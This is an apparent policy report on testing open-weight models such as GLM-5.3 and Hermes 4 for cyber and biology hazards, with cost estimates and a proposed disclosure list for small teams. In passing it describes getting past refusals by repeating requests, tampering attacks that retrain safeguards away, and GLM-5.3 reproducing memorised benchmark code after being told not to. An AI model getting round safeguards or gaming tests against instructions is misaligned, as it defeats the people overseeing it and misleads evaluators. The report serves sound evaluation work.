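Z.ai judged its next model, GLM-5.3, so good at hacking that it held the weights back for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag vary with the method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, estimated around four months, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its longer estimate on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular.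 In Irregular's earlier tests, GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set. The article also reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own Mythos.

The gap between open and closed models is smallest when the task is to find a flaw and largest when the model has to exploit it or keep an attack going. In Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a vulnerability-finding benchmark, just ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%, but only 54.4% on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Independent commercial tests show the same pattern. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in practice web applications, more than any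 of the five closed models tested, although those did not include the strongest restricted ones. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that when the evaluation company Vals had models break into simulated company networks, a restricted OpenAI model met 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model met 73%, but the gap widened when the models had to move from one company's network into another's.

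None of these tests measures uplift. AISI did not measure it in the Zero Energy exercise either, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out.

### Biology is mostly guesswork

There is far less public evidence on biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the details were right. The closest thing to an ability test comes from SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites TechCrunch for that finding and gives no separate scores for biology.

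The biology capability of open-weight models can be estimated indirectly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models first matched AISI's expert baseline on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology in 2024, and later exceeded it by up to 60%. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind closed ones in general. If the lag in biology is similar, the best open-weight models passed the expert baseline some time ago. However, a general estimate would not reveal whether a developer had filtered hazardous biology out of its training text.

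### Where Hermes and INTELLECT stand

None of the evaluations above covers a community release such as a Hermes or INTELLECT model. Z.ai alone had a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026. Deep Ignorance, which AISI helped build, is the only community project here with a government tester involved.

General benchmarks are the only way to compare the two groups' models with the stronger ones. The table combines the groups' own scores on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, with scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles similar to the hidden-string exercise.

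| Model | Weights | GPQA Diamond | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B | Open | 70.6 | Not reported | Not reported |
| INTELLECT-3 | Open | 74.4 | Not reported | Not reported |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | 90.4 | 32 (estimate) | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 91.4 | 39.3 | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 90.9 | 48.4 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 95.5 | 70.5 | 40.7 |
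| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 92.9 | 65.6 | 57.2 |

Hermes 4 and INTELLECT-3 score 16 to 21 points lower on science than the two newer open models. Differences in testing are unlikely to explain a gap this wide, since Nous Research and Prime Intellect got nearly the same GPQA score when they both tested DeepSeek R1. Someone choosing a downloadable model for an attack in late 2026 would have little reason to pick either one for its ability. They might still pick a small Hermes because it runs on a cheap machine or refuses less often.

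In the table, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond but earned only a little over half as many points on ExploitBench. A community model's score of 91% on GPQA would therefore not be enough to infer its hacking ability. The inference is safer for weak models, since a model that fails at ordinary programming and science is unlikely to be very capable in either hazard area.

### What a knowledge score means in a laboratory

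The best evidence on whether a model's knowledge helps people do laboratory work is a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group that could use language models or one that had only the internet. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the core of the workflow.

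Only four of the 77 people in the group with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

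That interval includes both a modest handicap and a large benefit. The main measure was even less informative because so few people finished. By a simple test of two proportions, the group with models would have needed about 13 finishers, against five in the other group, for the difference to be significant. The trial therefore rules out a dramatic effect on novices, but not one large enough to worry a biosecurity official.

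The models of mid-2025 did very well on written biology questions, but their users still mostly failed in the lab, which weakens the inference from a high benchmark score to real danger. Hermes 4 and INTELLECT-3 are no stronger than the leading models of that summer, so neither is likely to give a novice much more help.

The result applies less well to other users and later models. A trained biologist can tell good advice from bad and may gain more, as the specialists who worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 thought they did. Models also improved a great deal in the following year, especially at long tasks. A group could reasonably cite the trial to argue that a model at the level of 2025 does not need its own uplift study, but the trial would be a weak reason to skip a proxy benchmark on a model at the level of late 2026.

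### What further training changes

Nous Research's training made Llama 3.1 much more likely to answer requests, but in cyber, that kind of change hardly matters any more. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks CAISI gave it. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request. The picture is less clear in biology, where CAISI found that GLM-5.2 still held back on some sensitive questions, though on fewer than the American models did.

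According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, people who want a model without refusals already have plenty to choose from, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Another such model adds little to that supply unless it is more capable than the rest.

The important question is whether further training adds ability. The closest thing to a controlled case is GLM-5.3. Z.ai states that it has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stage after pretraining, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The gains in cyber look large. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often completed the first stages of a multi-stage attack but never finished one, whereas GLM-5.3 finished three of 13. Irregular may have changed the set of attacks between the two assessments, and Z.ai has a commercial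 interest in crediting its own methods. Still, if Z.ai's account is right, post-training alone can take a model from failing at long attacks to sometimes succeeding.

This matters most for Prime Intellect, because it also used reinforcement learning on long software tasks for INTELLECT-3. Its training was probably much smaller than Z.ai's and started from a weaker model. OpenAI's result is somewhat reassuring, since its researchers deliberately trained gpt-oss on biology and cybersecurity and still could not get it to the High level. Both cases depend on the starting model and the amount of effort, so neither shows conclusively how a community group's training affects hazardous capabilities.

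Hermes 4's results hint that the effect on science can be large too. Meta's Llama 3 paper reported that Llama 3.1 405B answered about half of the GPQA questions correctly, and Hermes 4 405B answered 70.6% of the Diamond set when it reasoned first. The two companies' set-ups differed, so the gap of roughly 20 points is approximate, but it is much bigger than INTELLECT-3's one-point lead over GLM-4.5-Air, probably because GLM-4.5-Air could already reason at length and Llama 3.1 could not. Casper and colleagues are probably right that the facts come mostly from pretraining, but teaching a model to work through a problem lets it use facts it already had, which would help someone planning an attack as much as someone taking an exam.

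### What would count as evidence

A fair test of Hermes or INTELLECT would compare the derivative with the original model after training the refusals out of both, and would give each the same tools and number of attempts. It could test knowledge with the harder version of WMDP-Bio that EleutherAI's project produced, and cyber ability with a benchmark such as CTF-Archive.

A raw base model does not follow instructions, so it may fail a test that it has the knowledge to pass. A tester who compared the finished model only with its base would then mistake nearly all of the finished model's advantage for new ability. The tester can correct for this by also testing an assistant model that the original developer trained from the same base. For INTELLECT-3, that model is Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. For Hermes 4, it is Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1, tested with reasoning prompts.

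The tester would also have to know how small a difference the test can detect. For a score near 40% on CTF-Archive's 285 puzzles, the standard error is about 2.9 points. Two such scores have to differ by roughly eight points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

1.96 × √2 × 2.9 ≈ 8.0

On the 868 questions of the harder biology test, the same calculation gives between four and five points. Testing both models on the same questions reduces the noise somewhat, because they tend to miss the same ones. An increase in hacking skill the size of INTELLECT-3's eight-point gain in programming would be barely detectable on CTF-Archive. A group that found no difference would therefore have to state how large a difference it could have missed.

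Memorised answers can also distort the measurement. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, and reached the correct answer that way. CAISI saw a milder sign of the same problem with GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that could not have leaked into the training data. If a derivative model's further training data included a public benchmark's solutions, the model's higher score would look like added hazard. Prime Intellect publishes its training data, so it could search that data for benchmark solutions.

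### Results a group could inherit

A group could rely on the hazard tests run by its base model's developer instead of running its own. The best case for this is Llama 3.1, because Meta ran uplift studies on it and described them in the Llama 3 paper.

Meta tested cyber uplift on 62 staff volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. In the chemical and biological weapons study, pairs of people with little or moderate scientific training spent six hours planning a fictitious attack. Some pairs had only the internet, and others also had a Llama model equipped with web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Specialists graded the plans. Meta found no significant uplift in either study and judged the risk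 of releasing the models to be low.

Those studies are stronger evidence than a multiple-choice score because they measured people's work. The cyber volunteers always used the model second, after some practice, which should have made the model look more helpful, so the null result is more convincing. But a small study that finds no significant uplift can't rule out a modest effect, and the laboratory trial didn't rule one out either.

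Nous Research could have cited Meta's results in the Hermes 4 report as partial support for the release. The results don't fully cover Hermes 4 because Meta ran its tests in 2024, with the tools of that year, on a model that did not reason at length. Hermes 4 reasons before it answers, does much better on hard science questions and refuses far less. Each of these differences might have raised the uplift, and the first two are differences in ability. It would be sensible to run a quick knowledge test on both models and rely on Meta's studies only if the scores were close.

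The developers of the other base models have published less safety testing for community releases to rely on. Casper and colleagues' survey found no tampering evaluation for Qwen3 or GLM-4.5. The survey did not cover ordinary hazard tests or ByteDance's Seed models, which include the base of Hermes 4.3. Özcan and colleagues complain that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. According to CAISI, Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, was still reporting no cyber or safeguard results for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It reported several cyber scores for GLM-5.3 two months later, when its model was good enough for the scores to help promote it.

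Outside testers have begun to fill the gap. A group that builds on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 can cite cyber test results from two governments, which was impossible for groups building on 2025 models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The government results also cover finished models, while a group often starts from the base version. If Z.ai is right that GLM-5.3 gained its hacking skill entirely in post-training, a derivative of the base version would not inherit that skill, and how much of it the derivative regained would depend on its own training. Published results for GLM-5.3 could therefore overstate or understate the derivative's skill, and only testing the derivative would show which.

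## Can a small team run these tests?

A team of ten that can train a large language model can also run automated hazard benchmarks, simple agent tests and a basic tampering evaluation on it. Computing power is a small part of the cost of all three. Expert red-teaming is harder because the team has to find specialists and protect their findings, and very few small groups could run a trial big enough to measure uplift.

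The table sorts the tests into five grades of effort. The staff times are rough estimates for a team that already runs ordinary benchmarks.

| Grade | Test | Staff time (estimate) | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated proxy benchmarks and refusal tests | One engineer, one week | Interpreting the score |
| 2 | Agent tests in sandboxes, for cyber and autonomy | One engineer, three weeks | Faulty set-ups and repeated runs |
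| 3 | Tampering evaluations | One engineer, four weeks | Hazardous training data and security |
| 4 | Expert red-teaming | Two outside specialists, two weeks | Access to experts and sensitive results |
| 5 | Human uplift trials | A research team, several months | Number of volunteers |

### Proxy benchmarks and refusal tests

Free software automates much of the work. AISI publishes Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, and Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests it created with Arcadia Impact in London and Canada's Vector Institute. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining the collection, which by then had more than 70 tests. These include GPQA, a set of hacking tasks called Cybench, and AgentHarm, which measures how well a model's safeguards hold up when it acts as an agent.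 EleutherAI's benchmarking software is also free.

Ready-made tests still need checking. Abbas and colleagues expect a newly added test to reproduce the original results to within 5%, but fairly often it does not, because researchers leave out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. A small team can run the same check by first testing a well-known model with a published score.

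The Hermes 4 report makes it possible to estimate the computing cost. Teknium and colleagues used 71,616 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips to train the 405-billion-parameter model. They add that evaluation jobs on their larger models can take "multiple days" on one DGX B200, a machine with eight of those chips. If a job takes three days, the calculation is:

3 days × 24 hours × 8 GPUs = 576 GPU-hours

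576 ÷ 71,616 ≈ 0.8%

The three-day figure is an assumption, but even a ten-day job would use only 2.7% as much computing as training. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) assumes $2.50 an hour for the older H100 chip, so 576 chip-hours would cost $1,440. B200s are faster and more expensive, so a few thousand dollars is a better guess.

Those jobs covered general benchmarks, but a biology benchmark would probably take no longer. Nous Research ran 454 LiveCodeBench problems 16 times each, generating 7,264 answers. Running the harder, 868-question version of WMDP-Bio eight times would take 6,944 answers, and a multiple-choice answer is usually shorter than a program. RefusalBench, a refusal test, needs only 830 replies from each model, plus a commercial model to judge them.

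Testing doesn't have to delay training either. Each of Nous Research's evaluation jobs kept one machine for itself, used any others that were idle, and released them when more important work needed them. This limits disruption, which Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary of Mougan and colleagues' work on proportionality, counts as a burden alongside compute and development effort.

Testing a model throughout its training can be expensive. EleutherAI published 154 snapshots of each of its 16 Pythia models, 2,464 in all, and Hugging Face cites researchers who found that evaluating snapshots can cost more than pretraining. A group that wants only to inform a release decision can avoid this expense by testing the finished model and one comparison model.

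Reading the result takes more skill than producing it. Suppose that the comparison model answers 40% of the 868 biology questions correctly and the new model answers 43%. If the tester treats the scores as separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is 4.6 points, so a gain of three points could easily be chance. Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing the models question by question instead. The tester subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and calculates:

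standard error = SD ÷ √N

SD is the standard deviation of those differences and N is the number of questions. If the new model alone answers 10% of the questions correctly, and the comparison model alone answers another 7% correctly, the standard deviation is 0.41 and the standard error is 1.4 points. The margin of error falls to 2.7 points, so the same three-point gain is probably real.

The format of the questions can also hide a gain in capability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. On a virology troubleshooting test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which models had to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A small team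 that used the easier version could wrongly conclude that its training had changed nothing.

If testers make a reasonable effort to elicit a model's abilities, a score far below that of human experts is fairly good evidence that the model would be little help in that field. A high score is mainly a reason to run more realistic tests.

### Agent tests

Agent tests need a sandbox for every attempt, and both companies already have some of the infrastructure. Nous Research used isolated containers run by the cloud company Modal to check the programs that Hermes 4 wrote for LiveCodeBench. Prime Intellect ran thousands of isolated environments while training INTELLECT-3.

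Cyber tests can be inexpensive. *SecProbe* (2026), which tests coding agents on software vulnerabilities, estimates a budget of about $5,000 for nine models to attempt all 353 tasks once with each of two agent programs. That is 6,354 attempts at about 79 cents each. At the same rate, testing a derivative and a comparison model with one agent program would cost about $560. Writing the tasks was also cheap, at about 64 cents each, because AI models did most of it.

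Other agent tests cost more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, an average of about $490 for each model on each benchmark. Costs vary widely, from 12 cents to $2,829 for a single run in figures that Hugging Face collected. The leaderboard's software spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines to finish in hours instead of weeks. A small team with fewer machines would wait longer but would not necessarily pay more.

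Most of these prices are for using commercial models. A group testing its own model would pay for processors instead, and might already own or rent them.

METR's RE-Bench tests autonomy with seven research engineering tasks, allowing eight hours for each on one to six H100s. One pass takes 56 to 336 GPU-hours ($140 to $840), less computing than the three-day job in the Hermes example. A single run of MLE-Bench, OpenAI's set of 75 data science competitions, costs about $5,500. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. OpenAI made a cheaper version that skips running the code, partly because many groups could not afford the full one. A small group would have little reason to start with anything more expensive than RE-Bench, especially if its model has had little training as an agent.

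Repeated runs raise the price. In one well-known case, an agent that succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run managed only 25% when it had to succeed eight times out of eight. Companies that want a dependable assistant care about the lower figure. An attacker who can try again cares about something else, the chance of succeeding at least once. If a model breaks into a system in 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is:

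1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A hazard test should report both the model's average score and how many tasks it solved in at least one of several attempts. Eight attempts at every *SecProbe* task by both models would cost about $4,400, which a company could afford but a volunteer group might not.

Broken tools are probably a bigger problem for a small team than money. Hugging Face reports test-environment errors in roughly 40% of runs on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks. On two benchmarks, agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call. A model that fails because its command line stopped responding can be mistaken for one that lacks the hazardous capability. When an agent fails every task, Abbas and colleagues require contributors to check the logs for an obvious fault. Reading hundreds of long transcripts could easily take more staff time than setting up the test.

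Success is more informative, provided that the solution was not in the training data.

### Tampering evaluations

A basic tampering evaluation needs surprisingly little computing, even on a large model. The longest attack on the small Deep Ignorance models used 305 million tokens of text on hazardous biology. Nous Research's training of Hermes 4 405B covered about 56 billion tokens. At the same speed per token, an equally long attack on that model would take:

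71,616 × 0.305 ÷ 56 ≈ 390 GPU-hours

This is an estimate, and a real attack might run less efficiently than Nous Research's carefully tuned training. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives about 24 GPU-hours. Results depend on the learning rate and other settings, so a careful team might try ten variations. On the largest model, that would take about 3,900 GPU-hours, or 5% of the original training compute. OpenAI's more elaborate approach to gpt-oss would take much more work.

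The harder part is finding suitable data. The papers EleutherAI's team used cover only topics related to the dangerous knowledge. To simulate a more realistic attack, a team would have to collect dangerous material and judge whether an attacker could get it too. An engineer without training in biology should not attempt this. A cyber attack is easier to simulate, because a team can train its model on ordinary hacking exercises.

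The team also ends up with a model that may be more dangerous than the one it plans to publish. It has to restrict who can copy the altered weights, and it has to delete them after testing. Groups that train on a network anyone can join, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2, would have to run this work on their own machines, since running it on the network could give strangers the altered model.

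A group without suitable hazardous data can still run a limited test by retraining the model on harmless text and checking whether refusals or hazard scores change. Casper and colleagues note that retraining on harmless text can also bring out harmful behaviour. The test is less useful for a model like Hermes 4, which already refuses little, but would be informative for a group that advertises its model's safeguards.

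### Expert red-teaming

Getting past a model's refusals does not require much expertise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. Judging the answers is harder, because only someone who has worked with the relevant organisms or chemicals can reliably tell whether a plausible laboratory plan would work or whether it omits the step that people usually get wrong.

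Large developers often get specialised tests from outside firms. The 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues studied included tests from SecureBio, Gryphon Scientific and Deloitte, among others. One of Anthropic's tests was a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. A small team cannot download such questions and would need an agreement with their owner.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) loosely estimates that its lightest level of outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take from several weeks to a few months, and that the next level would cost $1 million or more. These audits cover a company's safety and security practices in general, so a short red-teaming exercise should cost much less. Two biologists working full-time for two weeks at an assumed $150 an hour would cost $24,000. Nous Research and Prime Intellect could easily pay that, but a volunteer group probably could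 not.

The results need protection too. If an expert gets a working method out of the model, the transcript is hazardous. Before the exercise starts, the team has to decide who may read the transcripts, where to store them, and whom to tell about a serious finding. For a derivative model, the people told should include the developer of the base model, whose own users may face the same danger.

A small group that pays for these tests also gets only a partial answer. The Singapore Consensus says that the worst behaviour testers find is typically a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

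### Human uplift trials

The laboratory trial with 153 novices shows why a small team could not realistically run its own. Only 6.6% of the internet-only group finished the core tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from one success rate, p₁, to another, p₂, at the usual level of significance, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

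If a model doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula would give about 320 people in each group, or 640 in total. Paying all 640 an assumed $25 an hour for 40 hours would cost $640,000, not including laboratory space, equipment or supervision. An easier task would need fewer people but be a less realistic test of the threat.

A paper exercise would be cheaper. Meta's cyber study of Llama 3.1 needed no laboratory, but it used 62 of the company's own staff, about six times the size of a ten-person team. A small group could recruit students, but it would still need experts to write and grade the tasks.

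A group whose model is well behind the frontier could instead cite somebody else's trial, within the limits described in the previous section.

### No agreed threshold

Even after running a good test, a small group has no agreed way to interpret the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a separate framework for each of the largest developers. The thresholds in these frameworks describe kinds of harm or ability, such as whether a model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" in OpenAI's case, and do not include a benchmark score that a small group could adopt.

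Large developers can also respond to an uncertain result by adding protections. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. A group about to publish a model's weights would have to accept the uncertainty, test further or delay the release.

One way to interpret a model's benchmark score is to compare it with human experts' scores. Reed and colleagues suggest that performance below expert level can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. A small group can make this comparison for free wherever a benchmark's creators have published expert scores. The comparison works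 best for weak models, since a model that beats experts on a written test may still be no use in a laboratory.

A group can also set its own threshold before testing, for example by deciding to run a tampering evaluation if its model scores more than five points above the comparison model. Another team might choose a different number, but a public rule makes it harder to explain away a bad result. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined stated clearly what results would have proved its conclusions wrong.

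### Who has helped small groups

Public institutes have helped mainly by paying for tools. AISI funded the development and upkeep of Inspect Evals, and the foundation Open Philanthropy supported the volunteers who add tests to it. The volunteers work in groups of five to ten engineers for five weeks, with a project manager who reviews their plans. An engineer from a small developer could learn to build hazard tests this way, and the tests would be available to everyone.

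Direct help with testing is rarer. The clearest case is Deep Ignorance, where EleutherAI worked with AISI and the University of Oxford. Their help may be hard to repeat, because Deep Ignorance was a research project on a question that interested all three, and a routine check for a company two weeks before a launch may not interest them in the same way. AISI and CAISI have since published tests of much stronger open-weight models from large Chinese developers.

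Companies and platforms have helped with ordinary benchmarks. Teknium and colleagues thank Modal for sponsoring the computing for their LiveCodeBench tests, and two Hugging Face employees for technical support with the site's evaluation software. They do not acknowledge any help with hazard testing or mention having asked for it, so they may never have been refused.

The closest thing to a documented refusal involves private question sets. Abbas and colleagues say that researchers restrict access to these in different ways, which makes it hard for Inspect Evals to get results on them. Inspect Evals has AISI's backing, so a volunteer group will probably have more trouble. Abbas and colleagues want a central, trusted way to run such tests without exposing the questions. This would help small groups considerably, because they could submit a model and get back a score.

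Outside evaluators also tend to choose famous models. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that outside evaluations of bias, privacy and similar issues concentrated on American models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, followed by Chinese ones, and attributed this mainly to popularity. One independent project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, has paused evaluations of new models while its team works on making the results more reliable, according to Hugging Face.

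Sharing results would let the available outside help serve more teams. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has created a common format for test results, with converters for Inspect and EleutherAI's software, and collects submissions on Hugging Face. If five groups build on the same base model, one could test it and the others could reuse the scores, as long as they ran their own tests the same way.

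### How often small projects document risk, and why

Most small projects document no risks. Only 2.2% of the 456,545 usable models in the 2024 Hugging Face study described earlier had risk documentation. In the early version of the paper, Chakraborti and colleagues reported that 21.6% had a heading for risks in their cards, but about nine in ten of those sections were empty or automatically generated, often with only a phrase such as "More information needed".

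Individuals uploaded about 87% of the usable models, and a similar share had received no proposed changes from anyone else. The 2025 published version of *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, suggests several reasons why such developers write so little. Thorough evaluation takes money and effort that volunteers and short-term contributors may not be able to spare. Hugging Face's guidelines divide the work on a model card among a developer, a manager and a specialist in social effects, but one person may have to do all three jobs. In an internal Hugging Face study, people found the risk section the longest and hardest to complete. Developers may also fear that a frank account of risks will drive users away.

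Among the 7,092 models with enough public information to analyse, larger teams were more likely to document risks. Developers who reported an evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of also documenting risks, but careful developers may simply do both, so this does not show that evaluation leads to documentation. On the leaderboard, where developers competed on performance, companies were less likely than others to document risks even after accounting for team size, so a shortage of staff cannot fully explain the difference.

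A newer study by Reuel and colleagues gives more weight to incentives. It scored 186 reports that developers published when they released models, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. The scores covered seven areas of social impact, including bias, privacy and environmental effects, but not weapons or hacking. The study also left out models that community groups had fine-tuned from other developers' releases, such as Hermes 4. Non-profits averaged 0.56 and companies 0.55, so the averages do not reflect non-profits' smaller budgets. EleutherAI scored 0.61, Anthropic 0.51 and Z.ai 0.29. Two EleutherAI researchers were among the study's many authors, but the scoring followed a written guide and several people checked the results.

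The researchers also interviewed people at companies and non-profits in September 2025. One interviewee from a non-profit mentioned a lack of research staff, and one from a company said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Nous Research and Prime Intellect currently have little reason of this kind to run hazard tests, because their customers mostly want capable models and the laws on frontier AI do not require such tests of them. Both companies could afford the simpler tests, so lack of demand explains the gap in their reports better than lack of money.

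### A minimum disclosure for a team of ten

A small team could publish the following items with any major release. Each requires either a test from one of the five grades or an explanation of why the team did not run that test.

| Grade | What to publish |
|---|---|
| 1 | Scores on one biology proxy benchmark for the new model and a comparison model, with the number of questions, the number of runs and the margin of error |
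| 1 | The refusal rate on a named set of prompts, with a note on whether a high or low rate counts as good |
| 1 | The biology score, chosen in advance, that would have led to more tests or a delay |
| 2 | Results on one public cyber benchmark, with the tools, time limit, attempts per task and share of runs that failed for technical reasons |
| 2 | One autonomy test, if the team trained the model for long tasks |
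| 3 | The effect of one retraining attack on both models' hazard scores, with the data, tokens and GPU-hours used |
| 4 | The names and hours of any outside experts, and their general conclusion; if none took part, whom the team asked |
| 5 | Any uplift study by others that the team relies on, and how the new model differs from the one in that study |

A team releasing a derivative model should compare it with the original developer's finished assistant, for the reasons given in the previous section. A team that pretrains its own model could compare it with a popular open model of similar size.

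The whole list is affordable for a company like Nous Research. Suppose that the team runs a full three-day evaluation on both models, retrains each on 305 million tokens, and then evaluates both again. For models the size of Hermes 4 405B, this would take:

4 × 576 + 2 × 390 = 3,084 GPU-hours

A full evaluation takes about 4.3% of the compute Nous Research used to train the model. The hazard benchmarks are a fraction of that work, so they would probably take less. The agent tests would add perhaps a few thousand dollars. By the staff estimates above, the first three grades would take one engineer about eight weeks, or a tenth of a ten-person team's working time over two months.

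Reporting the tests should take a day or two. The STREAM checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks mostly covers facts that the tester already has, such as the model version, the scoring method and the safeguards that were active. In the three reports from large developers that Reed and colleagues examined, even the best-documented test fully or partly met only 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. A small team that published its threshold in advance, with one sample question and its full test settings, would report three things that none of those companies fully reported.

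A volunteer group with no budget could start with the first three rows. It could run the biology benchmark on a smaller version of its model, or borrow time on a sponsor's machines, as Nous Research did for its programming tests. It can write "not tested" beside any item it cannot complete, so that anyone who builds on the model knows which tests still need to be done.
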